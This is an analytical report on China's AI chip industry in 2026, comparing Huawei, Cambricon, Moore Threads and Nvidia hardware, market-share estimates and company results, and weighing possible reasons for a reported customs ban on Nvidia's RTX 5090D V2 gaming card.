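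In June 2026 China's planning agency was drafting a five-year plan to spend 2 trillion yuan, about $295 billion, on a national network of AI data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PCWPlus.hu's *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*. At least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips, would be Chinese, which would create demand for domestic chips. State telecoms companies such as China Mobile would run most of the data centres and connect them by 2028.

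*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as squeezing out Nvidia and AMD. But buyers can't meet an 80% target if Chinese factories don't make enough chips, and *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) warned that limited output could delay the network.

Some subsidies go to users of Chinese chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on these chips. Technology companies had complained that the chips used more power than Nvidia's.

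Direct grants can be small compared with sales. Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs only AI chips, booked 123 million yuan in one-off government grants in the first nine months of 2026, according to its quarterly accounts, 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). That was about 3% of its net profit of 3.7 billion yuan. The figure excludes grants that a company receives regularly as part of its normal business, so the total may be higher.

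The protected market probably matters more, because sales of today's chips pay for the design of the next ones. At Moore Threads, for example, gross profit (revenue minus the cost of making the products) rose from 485 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025 to 1,766 million in the same period of 2026, according to 卜 (2026), in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈*. Research spending rose 56% to 1,340 million, implying about 860 million a year earlier. Gross profit therefore went from covering a little over half of the company's research to covering all of it, with more than 400 million yuan left for other expenses.

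Chinese AI companies bear some of the cost of this protection. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60%, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei told customers that components were in short supply, which may well be true, but it would find it harder to raise the price that much if customers could freely order an H200 instead.

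### The main chips beside the H20 and H200

The table uses the US measure of computing power, total processing performance, for all chips. An asterisk marks a Chinese maker's claim, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Chip | Maker | Date | Total processing performance | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2024 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | Nvidia | 2024 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s |
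| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 2025 | 12,800* | 128 GB* | 3,200 GB/s* |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | 2026 | 8,000* | 128 GB* | 1,600 GB/s* |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | 2026 | 8,000* | 144 GB* | 4,000 GB/s* |
| Ascend 960 | Huawei | Planned for 2027 | 16,000* | 288 GB* | 9,600 GB/s* |
| MLU370-X8 (two Siyuan 370 chips) | Cambricon | 2022 | 2,048* | 48 GB* | 614 GB/s* |
| Zhenwu 810E | Alibaba | January 2026 | – | 96 GB* | – |
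| Zhenwu M890 | Alibaba | May 2026 | – | – | – |
| MTT S5000 | Moore Threads | 2024 | 8,000* | 80 GB* | 1,600 GB/s* |

Huawei gave the figures for the 950 and 960 in September 2025, before most of these chips existed, so the finished products may differ. Cambricon has not published a comparable specification for the newer Siyuan 590, so claims about its performance are hard to check.

Chinese officials justified their instructions against the H20 by saying that Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan chips now matched it on the relevant work, according to The Next Web. The claim holds for Huawei in computing power, since the Ascend 910C has more than five times as much as the H20 on paper. It should therefore be much better at training and at processing long prompts.

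Generating answers, however, depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the H20 has 25% more of it than the 910C and two and a half times as much as the 950PR. The 950DT is the first Ascend chip to match the H20's bandwidth. A Chinese company that mostly served chatbot users therefore had a good technical reason to still want H20s in 2025.

The H200 is harder for Huawei to match because it has about twice the computing power of either 950 chip. Only the 960 exceeds it on paper. Huawei has split the 960 into two versions and brought both launches forward. The 960DT will arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

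According to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), the DT version is for training and for generating answers, and the PR version is for processing prompts and for recommendation systems. Processing a prompt needs fast arithmetic but little memory bandwidth, so Huawei can give the PR chips cheaper memory and save its fastest memory for the DT chips. Huawei plans to follow with the Ascend 970 in 2028. Even if it keeps to this schedule, the 960 will appear about three years after Nvidia's H200, and Nvidia has already moved on to Blackwell and later designs.

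Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, launched the Zhenwu M890 in the same month as the reported ban on the RTX 5090D V2. The Next Web quotes an Alibaba executive claiming "scaled mass production". IDC credits T-Head with 7% of the market in the first half of 2026, or roughly 140,000 chips, so Alibaba can produce in volume. Most of those chips must have been earlier models, since the M890 came out near the end of the period.

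### Linking weaker chips together

A developer who can't buy fast chips can divide the work among a larger number of slower ones. If 1,000 H200s need 100 milliseconds of arithmetic for one training step, 1,000 Ascend 950DTs, which have half the computing power, would need about 200 milliseconds, and 2,000 would need about 100. The chips must then exchange their partial results. The Huawei system remains competitive if this exchange takes 20 milliseconds, for a total of 120, but if it takes 100, the chips are idle for half of each step.

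Huawei has therefore put much of its effort into the links between chips. It claims 2,000 GB/s of link bandwidth for each Ascend 950, compared with 900 GB/s for Nvidia's H200. Nvidia usually joins eight H200s in a server and connects the servers over a slower network, while Huawei's Atlas 950 system joins 8,192 chips using the company's own UnifiedBus technology. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times, argues that "system-level competitiveness matters more than ever" and that Huawei's effective gap with Nvidia is narrowing.

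Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 such systems, which it calls "supernodes", to over 370 customers, its rotating chairman David Wang said in September. He didn't say how many chips each contained, so the number of systems gives little idea of their total computing power. Wang also said that Huawei's largest clusters could support up to a million processors, which is a design limit rather than the size of an existing cluster.

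DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. On paper, 160,000 of them would have the computing power of about 81,000 H200s (160,000 × 8,000 ÷ 15,832), eight times that of the batch of 10,000 that ByteDance reportedly received. DeepSeek plans to use them to run its models, which requires much less communication between chips than training does.

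Large systems also break down more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A system with twice as many equally reliable chips would fail about every hour and a half. After each failure, the system loses some work and has to restart from a saved copy.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, used 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 for the same amount of computation, according to an April 2025 comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power but drew 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's, which has 72 Blackwell chips and can't be sold by Nvidia in China.

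The extra electricity a CloudMatrix uses costs little compared with the system's price. At 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a CloudMatrix running all year would use about $390,000 of electricity, while Nvidia systems with the same computing power would use about $170,000. The $220,000 difference is less than 3% of the roughly $8 million that Huawei reportedly charged for a CloudMatrix. If a province halves the bill, the Huawei user pays $195,000, slightly more than an Nvidia user would pay at full price, so the subsidies reported in November 2025 are about large enough to cancel the disadvantage. The local grid still has to supply the extra power, which is easier in Inner Mongolia than in most other places.

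### Manufacturing, memory and software

SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's chips with older equipment than its Taiwanese rival TSMC uses for Nvidia's. The most advanced chip factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can do this, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China. SMIC instead uses light with a longer wavelength and builds up each fine pattern in several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip. The resulting transistors are also larger and use more energy than TSMC's, which explains much of the 910C's high power consumption.

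The share of usable chips, or yield, then determines how many processors a factory gets from each silicon wafer. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its AI chips to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. A die (a single piece of silicon) for the Ascend 910 series measures roughly 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer:

- At a 20% yield, 16 dies work. The 910C needs two, so the wafer provides 8 processors.
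- At 40%, it provides 16.
- At 60%, it would provide 24.

SMIC can double Huawei's supply of chips by improving its yield, without buying new machines. The actual numbers vary because Huawei can switch off a few faulty cores and sell the die as a slower model.

Huawei got dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. According to government officials cited by CSIS, TSMC made more than two million for Huawei before late 2024, on orders placed through intermediaries that hid the real customer. Those dies would be enough for about a million 910Cs, so Huawei's shipments in 2025 and 2026 may overstate what Chinese factories can produce by themselves.

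The other scarce part is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips with thousands of tiny vertical connections running through each stack. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate production, and US controls have cut Chinese chip designers off from their latest products. DeepSeek's order alone would need about 23 million gigabytes (160,000 × 144 GB), as much as 240,000 H20s contain.

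Huawei has responded by designing its own memory, beginning with the Ascend 950. The Straits Times notes that Huawei has revealed little about the memory's production. It is therefore unclear how many chips Huawei can equip, and the number of good stacks a factory can deliver matters more than the quality of the design. The 60% price rise suggests a shortage of some component. Huawei didn't say which, but memory is a plausible candidate because the 950DT has the faster and larger memory of the two 950 chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that its supply could not keep up with demand.

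Software limits the use of the chips that Huawei can deliver. Developers have written AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since 2007, and CUDA runs only on Nvidia's hardware. Most developers never write CUDA code themselves. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls thousands of small routines that engineers have tuned for Nvidia's chips over many years. To run the same model on another chip, engineers have to write and tune an equivalent of each routine the model uses. A missing routine stops the program, and a badly tuned one can waste most of the chip's speed.

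This work is much easier for inference than for training. A company that serves one popular model to millions of people can pay engineers to tune the few routines the model needs and quickly recover the cost. Researchers developing a new model constantly change its design and may need new routines each week. Training runs also last for weeks, so rare faults that hardly matter in a chatbot can ruin an expensive experiment.

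The practices of Chinese AI companies fit this explanation. The Straits Times reports that leading developers such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia's chips, then use more Chinese chips to run the finished models. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed and gone back to Nvidia for training. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, made the same distinction between training and running models in July 2026.

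Huawei had 5,270 monthly active developers in September, by Wang's count, while Nvidia counts its CUDA developers in the millions. Nvidia's figure includes registered developers, many of whom may rarely write code, but that can't account for a gap of this size. Having few developers is less of an obstacle for Huawei as long as most of its sales go to a few large customers with their own engineers. It's a bigger problem for universities, small companies and hobbyists, who might otherwise buy an Nvidia graphics card.

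### Output and market share in 2026

The estimates disagree widely about how much of the market Nvidia has kept.

| Estimate | What it covers | Foreign share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, October | Shipments, January to June 2026 | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28%, T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4%, Hygon 3%, others not listed |
| TrendForce, June | AI server market, forecast for 2026 | 21% | 79% |
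| TrendForce, August | Domestic AI accelerator market, forecast | – | 90% |
| Bernstein, early 2026 | AI accelerators, forecast for 2026 | Nvidia 8% | – |

TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, forecast in June that Chinese chip suppliers would have 56% of China's AI chip market and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would have 23%, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports TrendForce's August forecast and Bernstein's. TrendForce also expected Chinese companies to ship over 83% more high-end AI processors in 2026 than in 2025.

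According to IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

The 678,000 figure is still puzzling because Huang said in May that Nvidia's share was zero. Licensed chips can account for only a small part of it. Nvidia's Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 26 July were below $890 million, which would buy fewer than 30,000 H200s at $30,000 each, or about 74,000 H20s at perhaps $12,000 each. Smuggled chips must account for some of the rest, though The Straits Times describes the smuggled quantities of Nvidia's most advanced chips as modest. Distributors and server makers may also have been selling chips that entered China earlier.

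凤凰网科技's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC didn't specify which products made up Nvidia's share. IDC may have counted workstation and gaming cards that buyers put into servers. If so, some of the 678,000 were RTX 5090D V2s, and part of Nvidia's remaining share came from the kind of product that customs reportedly banned in May.

When shares are measured by number of chips, a small inference card also counts as much as an H200 with many times its computing power. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that 1.016 million of the chips, about half the total, were specialised AI processors rather than GPUs. Huawei's share of the country's computing power could be higher or lower than 28%, depending on which Ascend models it shipped.

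Huawei seems to be ahead of earlier expectations. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. If each of the 572,000 chips that IDC counted used two dies, Huawei would have needed over 1.1 million dies in six months. SMIC may have produced more than planned, or Huawei may have used dies from its stock. Some of the chips may also have been older models with a single die.

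The Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that Huang had called his Chinese competitors "giants". This description fits Huawei, but fits the others much less well. Cambricon's 5% share amounts to about 100,000 chips in half a year, when its revenue was 6.0 billion yuan. That is around 60,000 yuan ($9,000) per chip, even counting revenue from other products, and well below the price of an H200.

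### Graphics cards

A gaming card is in some ways harder to design than an AI chip. An AI chip has to do a few kinds of arithmetic well, and its maker can send engineers to help each large customer. A gaming card has to run thousands of games that studios tested mainly on Nvidia and AMD cards. It does this through a driver, the software that translates a game's instructions for the card. Players expect a new game to work on the day it comes out.

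Moore Threads and Lisuan, a younger company from Shanghai, are the best-known Chinese makers of graphics cards. The arithmetic speeds below are in trillions of operations a second on 32-bit numbers, which games mostly use.

| | MTT S80 | Lisuan 7G106 | RTX 5080 | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Moore Threads | Lisuan | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| First shown or sold | 2022 | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
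| Arithmetic speed | 14 | 24 | 56 | 105 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 12 GB | 16 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 448 GB/s | – | 960 GB/s | 1,344 GB/s |

On paper, the S80 was in the class of Nvidia's mid-range RTX 3060, but in early independent tests it trailed Nvidia cards several years older and couldn't run some games at all, which showed how much the driver matters. Moore Threads has improved the driver many times since. In December 2025 it announced a gaming chip, Lushan, with a claimed fifteenfold gain over the S80 in major games. Lushan uses a new design, Huagang, which the company still described as a focus of its research in October 2026, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026).

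Lisuan's 7G106 is closer to a modern Nvidia card, though only a cheap one. In July 2025 the company presented a score of 2,268 for it in 3DMark's Steel Nomad, a standard graphics test. Nvidia's RTX 4060, released in 2023, scores about the same, and the RTX 5080 scores about 8,000. Lisuan chose which tests to show, so the gap in ordinary games may be wider.

Asia Times makes a much bolder comparison for the newer LX 7G100, which is "said to be equivalent to Nvidia's RTX 4080", but doesn't name who said so. The same article describes the RTX 5080 as several times faster than the best available Chinese card. The two claims can't both be right, because the RTX 5080 is only slightly faster than the RTX 4080. The lower estimate is far more credible because it agrees with Lisuan's own score for the 7G106.

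Memory also limits what these cards can do for AI. A small language model with 8 billion weights needs about 5 GB at 4 bits per weight. The S80 could generate at most 90 tokens a second with it (448 GB/s ÷ 5 GB), compared with 192 for the RTX 5080 and 269 for the V2. Even if software reached only half of the S80's limit, that would be fast enough for one person. Of the four cards, only the V2 can hold the model with 32 billion weights, which needs 18 GB. Lisuan has announced a professional card with 24 GB, which could also hold it. Reliable independent AI tests of these cards are scarce, so the gap in practice is uncertain. Developers would also have to adapt programs written for CUDA.

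A gamer who can no longer get a V2 will therefore probably choose the RTX 5080. The unrestricted RTX 5090 is 30% to 68% faster than the RTX 5080, according to media reports cited by Asia Times. Since the V2 nearly matches the RTX 5090 in games, the RTX 5080 is roughly 25% to 40% slower than the V2. The Lisuan card is well under half as fast as the RTX 5080.

Peddie argues that the ban does not speed up the adoption of Chinese chips. He is right about gaming, at least while the RTX 5080 remains on sale. His argument is weaker for AI developers who used several V2s in a server. The RTX 5080, with 16 GB of memory, is a poor replacement for the 24 GB V2, so some of these developers could reasonably have rented or bought Chinese data-centre chips instead.

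### What the makers sold in 2026

China's listed chip companies were growing quickly before the ban and continued to do so after it. The figures for July to September come from 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) and 上海证券报. Those for the GPU designer MetaX come from 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*.

| Company | Revenue, yuan | Change on a year earlier | Change on the previous quarter | Net profit, yuan |
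|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 5.86 billion | +45% | +16% | 1,048 million |
| Cambricon | 3.53 billion | +104% | +13.5% | 1,404 million |
| Moore Threads | 1.55 billion | +1,774% | +55% | 49 million |
| MetaX (forecast) | 1.22 to 1.78 billion | +279% to +455% | – | −25 to +105 million |

Moore Threads' growth of 1,774% is so high mainly because its sales in the same quarter of 2025 were only about 83 million yuan. Hygon's revenue includes sales of ordinary server processors as well as AI chips.

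None of these reports links a change in sales to the ban on the RTX 5090D V2. Cambricon attributes its results to its expansion into new markets and the spread of AI applications. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) also cites strong Chinese demand for homegrown chips, which could result from the whole campaign against Nvidia's data-centre products as well as the US controls.

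Moore Threads is the most likely beneficiary of the ban because it makes both AI chips and gaming cards. Its revenue rose by about 550 million yuan from the second quarter to the third. That equals the launch price of about 33,500 V2s, so the lost imports could in principle have been large enough to explain the increase. But the company attributes its growth to demand for AI computing and products such as the MTT S5000, a data-centre chip, according to 每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程：第三季度净利润为4926.04万元 同比环比均扭亏为盈* (2026). It also plans a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with JD.com's cloud business. A few orders of that kind could account for the whole increase, even if no gamers switched brands.

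The accounts are less clear about future demand. Cambricon's inventory grew 41% in three months to 11.7 billion yuan, more than three times its quarterly revenue, and Moore Threads' inventory of 3.4 billion yuan exceeded its revenue for the first nine months. 中国证券报 interprets Cambricon's purchases as an effort to lock in scarce manufacturing capacity, and Moore Threads also mentions strategic stockpiling. But Cambricon's advance payments from customers fell from 188 million to 141 million yuan, which could be an early sign of weaker orders. Huawei's price rise suggests that demand still exceeded supply in September, so for now stockpiling is the better explanation for the large inventories.

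Cambricon aims for at least 100 billion yuan of total revenue from 2026 through 2028, which would require much faster growth. If its fourth quarter matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about 13 billion yuan, and it will need to average 43 billion a year in 2027 and 2028. To sell that much, it would need several times its present supply of chips and memory, and customers would still need a reason to prefer its chips to Nvidia's.

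## Why Beijing might ban a gaming card

Chinese officials have published no reason for the reported ban on the RTX 5090D V2. Commentators often explained it as protection for Chinese chip makers, since keeping Nvidia's products out can give customers a reason to buy domestic ones. Others saw it as an attempt to stop AI companies from using the card, a refusal to accept products with reduced performance, a signal to Washington or a security measure.

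Four facts help test these explanations. Customs reportedly banned only one graphics card, the RTX 5080 stayed on sale, the listing came on the last day of the summit, and no Chinese graphics card came close to the V2. The table covers graphics cards and AI chips separately because the facts support opposite conclusions about them.

| Explanation | Only one card banned | RTX 5080 still on sale | Date in the summit | No Chinese card to match |
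|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting Chinese graphics cards | Against | Against | Neutral | Against |
| Protecting Chinese AI chips | For | For | Neutral | Neutral |
| Closing a route to Blackwell chips | For | Partly for | Neutral | Neutral |
| Refusing reduced products | For | For | Neutral | Neutral |
| Sending Washington a signal | Neutral | Neutral | For | Slightly against |
| Security | Against | Against | Neutral | Neutral |

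### Protecting Chinese chip makers

The broker XTB, in *China shuts the door on Nvidia. Beijing bets on domestic chips!* (2026), took the ban as a sign that Beijing expects its technology companies to rely more on domestic chips. Asia Times wrote that the ban left more of the market to Lisuan, Moore Threads and Biren, but that some observers doubted Chinese consumers would switch to local cards.

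Those doubts are justified for gaming. A government that wanted to help Lisuan would keep out Nvidia's cheap cards, which are the ones Lisuan can compete with. Few people ready to spend 16,499 yuan on a V2 would settle for a Lisuan card in the class of the RTX 4060, and they could still buy an RTX 5080.

The argument is stronger for AI chips. Developers were using the V2 for AI, although HKEPC's contact at a board maker said the ban would do nothing for Chinese AI chips because Nvidia had already locked the card's AI computing power. The card is much better suited to inference than to training, and officials wanted to reserve inference for Chinese processors when they offered companies H200s in July.

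The V2 plausibly competed with Chinese inference chips. At the launch price, three V2s cost 49,497 yuan and together have 72 GB of memory and 4,032 GB/s of bandwidth. Cambricon was earning at most about 60,000 yuan per AI chip. Shop prices for the V2 may have risen by then, and a buyer also needs a server for the cards. The RTX 5080 has only 16 GB of memory, so it was much less of a competitor, which would explain why customs left it alone.

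Specialists on Chinese technology policy also see self-reliance behind Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the Trump administration's hope of keeping China dependent on American AI technology doesn't fit with Beijing's push for self-reliance. The German research institute MERICS describes a compromise in its paper *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. Beijing let a few important developers of large models buy the H200, but limited imports and otherwise pushed for self-sufficiency.

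If officials applied the same reasoning to the V2, they would have asked what it offered that Chinese chips didn't. It offered little to a company running a mid-sized model on a server, but a great deal to hobbyists and small studios, because an Ascend server isn't a practical replacement for a desktop card. Officials may have accepted the loss to these users or never considered it. Rhodium and MERICS were writing about the H20 and H200, so their analysis is better evidence of a motive for the wider campaign than for this listing.

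### Closing a route to Blackwell

The Kdnet columnist quoted by Asia Times described the ban as "cutting off a back channel" that gave Chinese developers Blackwell computing power despite the export controls. The Next Web called the card a workaround and said buyers could install it in racks in large numbers.

This describes an effect of the ban well, but it doesn't fully explain the motive. The export controls are American, and Beijing has no reason to enforce them. It would want to close the route only if the route undermined a Chinese policy, and the obvious candidate is the instruction to buy Chinese chips. This explanation is therefore mostly a version of the one that Beijing is protecting Chinese AI chips.

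Customs might have acted in spring 2026 partly because officials had more reason to notice the V2 than in 2025. They had by then moved against the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D and the H200, so companies that still wanted Nvidia hardware had to look further down its range. Mujtaba had recently drawn attention to JD.com's offer of the V2 for AI, and companies were reportedly refitting the card with more memory.

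The RTX 5080 is also a Blackwell card, so the ban closed only the most useful part of the route. Purchases of other Nvidia cards are a bigger difficulty. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* relayed a Financial Times report that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million gaming and workstation GPUs to offset a shortage of AI computing power. A week later, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that those three companies had ordered more than three million of a new workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500. If Beijing meant to stop AI companies from using such cards, it had made little progress.

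But some of the million GPUs may have entered China before the ban, and none of the Pro 5500s had. Nvidia plans to start shipping them commercially in the first quarter of 2027, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026). Officials could still intervene, as they did with the RTX Pro 6000D.

Chinese officials may also have changed their minds since May. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese production of AI chips doubled in 2026 but still fell short of what the largest companies wanted. Officials had already relaxed their position on the H200 in the summer. The October orders are therefore weak evidence of what Beijing wanted in May.

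### Refusing reduced products

HKEPC's contact admitted not knowing the reason for the ban, but thought it highly likely that the Chinese government considered the V2 "an insulting and downgraded product", in the translation Mujtaba quotes. Peddie writes that unnamed industry analysts similarly speculated that Beijing objected to a second-tier card at a flagship price. He interprets this as a matter of either consumer protection or national dignity.

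National dignity explains Beijing's choice of products surprisingly well. Nvidia weakened the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D and the V2 for the Chinese market, but it sells the RTX 5080 there without weakening it. Chinese regulators had also reportedly found Howard Lutnick's comment about selling China America's fourth-best chip insulting, and the antitrust authority had objected to degraded products.

A principle of refusing products weakened for China doesn't explain why customs also kept out the H200, which Nvidia had not weakened. The delay is also hard to explain. The V2 was just as weak when it went on sale in August 2025, and the internet regulator acted against the RTX Pro 6000D only a month later, yet Beijing waited nine months to ban the V2.

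Chinese gamers may not have felt insulted either. A columnist from Henan who writes as "Renjian Siliang", also quoted by Asia Times, thought most of them would see no difference between the RTX 5090 and the reduced version at 4K. Gamers did have grounds to complain about the price, but the reported ban applied only at the border, and a consumer-protection measure would presumably have stopped shops from selling their existing stock.

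Chinese companies do not seem to reject cut-down products on principle. Kwon writes that they avoided the RTX Pro 6000D because it cost too much for its performance, then ordered the similar Pro 5500 in huge numbers once computing power became scarcer. If officials let those cards in during 2027, it will be hard to argue that Beijing rejects cut-down products on principle either.

### Sending Washington a signal

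Tom's Hardware suggested that the ban, together with the restrictions on the H200, might be Beijing's way of telling the United States that China doesn't need weakened American chips. XTB found it hard not to see the ban as "a political statement and a demonstration of strength". The Next Web also thought the ban mattered more as a signal than for the sales Nvidia would lose.

Another theory is that Beijing wanted something to bargain with. The British opinion site UnHerd interpreted the September 2025 order against Nvidia's chips this way, arguing from its timing that China might want negotiating leverage more than a real ban. If so, Beijing would let the other side know what it wanted in return for lifting the ban. A government trying to demonstrate its independence would not make such an offer, because doing so would show that it still wanted the chips.

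Both theories work only if Washington knew about the ban, and Beijing did little to make sure it did. Customs published nothing. HKEPC wrote that the ban surprised Nvidia, and Jamieson Greer said nobody discussed chip export controls at Thursday's meeting. The Financial Times published its report four days after the delegation went home. XTB wrongly dates the first reports to the visit itself, which makes the ban look more like a public gesture than it was.

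Chinese authorities can send a public signal when they want to, as when the antitrust regulator published its finding against Nvidia on its own initiative during the Madrid trade talks in September 2025. An official could have leaked the customs document to send a message that Beijing could deny, but the newspaper's sources could also have been people in the trade with no such aim.

Banning the V2 would also have been a poor way to show that China could do without Nvidia, because China had nothing to replace the card with. Within about three months, Beijing was letting ByteDance and Tencent import Nvidia's H200s.

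### Security

The Next Web lists a national-security review only as one of several possible bases for the ban. China's internet regulator had already questioned Nvidia about back doors in the H20 and, according to Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), labelled some American graphics processors a security risk.

A back door in the V2 would probably also affect the RTX 5080, since Nvidia uses the same generation of chip design and much of the same software for both. A regulator worried about one would have banned both cards and warned existing owners. It would also have been reluctant to let H200s into the data centres of ByteDance and Tencent, which hold personal data on hundreds of millions of people.

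Officials may still have cited security in an internal document, because Chinese law makes it easier to ban an import for security reasons than to help an industry. Such a document would show the legal basis for the ban but not necessarily the motive.

### Whether Beijing chose the date

The V2 had been on sale for about nine months, or roughly 180 Chinese working days, and Huang spent three of those days in Beijing. If customs had picked a day at random, the chance of it falling during his visit would have been one in 60. That looks like good evidence that someone chose the date deliberately.

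Commentators would have found meaning in many other dates. Besides the May summit, the nine months included the Madrid talks, Trump's approval of H200 sales in December and the new American licensing rule in January. About 40 of the 180 working days in that period fell within five working days of one of these four events. A ban timed at random would therefore have had a 22% chance of falling near one of them, so a coincidence of this kind is not very surprising.

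Customs reportedly began blocking the H200 in January, shortly after the Trump administration announced its conditions for selling it, according to Trivium China's *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026). The American decision had just made H200 imports possible and customs agents needed to know what to do, which explains the timing without assuming that Beijing was sending a signal. The V2, by contrast, had never needed an American licence, and no known change in US rules would explain why customs acted against it in mid-May.

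Choosing the date deliberately would also have carried some risk, since a leak could have embarrassed Xi while he was hosting a state visit. Perhaps a senior official approved it anyway. It seems at least as likely that the people who maintain the list thought one graphics card was too minor to raise with anyone involved in the summit. Officials can't have planned the date around Huang long in advance, because he joined the trip only that week, but they could have planned it around Trump.

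Better evidence could settle the question:

- The customs file might show which agency asked for the listing and when. A request from before the visit that left the date open would point to coincidence.
- If customs added many unrelated products on 15 May, or usually updated the list in the middle of the month, the date was probably routine.
- If a Chinese official told American negotiators about the ban that week, or later offered to lift it in return for something, the date was probably a choice.

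For now coincidence is somewhat more likely, mainly because Beijing kept the ban quiet.

### Ranking the explanations

1. **Protecting Chinese AI chips**, by closing a route that let companies avoid buying them, has the most support. It explains why customs chose the V2 and spared the RTX 5080, and it matches what officials were doing with data-centre chips.
2. **Refusing reduced products** comes next. It fits the choice of card about as well, but not the treatment of the H200 or the nine-month delay. Resentment of such products may have made the decision easier without being the main reason.
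3. **Sending Washington a signal** depends almost entirely on the date.
4. **Security** is a plausible legal pretext and an unlikely motive.
5. **Protecting Chinese graphics cards** has the least support, because customs left the RTX 5080 on sale.

The evidence for this ranking is weak. No official has given a motive, even anonymously, and the only person in the trade who offered one was guessing. The ranking is based on which products Beijing kept out and when, but officials can make such choices for several reasons at once, or for different reasons with different products, and a single internal memo could overturn it. There may be no motive to find, since Colorful said in June that China had made no decision to ban the card.

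## Where Chinese buyers found computing power after the ban

The reported ban on the RTX 5090D V2 applied to imports, so Chinese buyers could still get the card while domestic stocks lasted. After that they had to choose another card, pay grey-market prices or rent chips elsewhere. Large AI companies were already renting Nvidia's best processors in Southeast Asian data centres, a practice the US government moved to restrict in November 2026.

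### The card after 15 May

Colorful was still making and selling the V2 in June. Mujtaba expected black-market dealers to smuggle cards stranded outside China into other countries or sell them directly to AI companies. Both are plausible, since Nvidia had made the card only for China, but he didn't report any such sales.

JD.com had already removed its page for AI GPUs when Mujtaba reported the ban, so the page offers little evidence of the ban's effect. The retailer could also have kept selling the RTX 5090D V2 to gamers on its ordinary pages.

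In his May report on the ban, Mujtaba wrote that the Nvidia and AMD cards Chinese gamers could still buy were constantly rising in price. Chinese customs can't have caused all of this, because the RTX 5090 also more than doubled in price in the United States. A higher price for the V2 after 15 May would therefore not by itself show that the ban had made it scarce.

A better test of the ban's effect is the V2's price relative to the RTX 5080, which customs did not block. At launch the V2 cost 16,499 yuan, about twice the RTX 5080's 8,299 yuan. A worldwide shortage that raised both prices by the same percentage would leave this ratio unchanged, while a ban on the V2 alone would raise it. The ratio would still understate the ban's effect, because gamers switching to the RTX 5080 would raise its price too.

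For AI developers, the RTX 5080 was a poor substitute, and some bought old data-centre hardware instead. On 24 June, James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. Buyers were also repurposing gaming GPUs.

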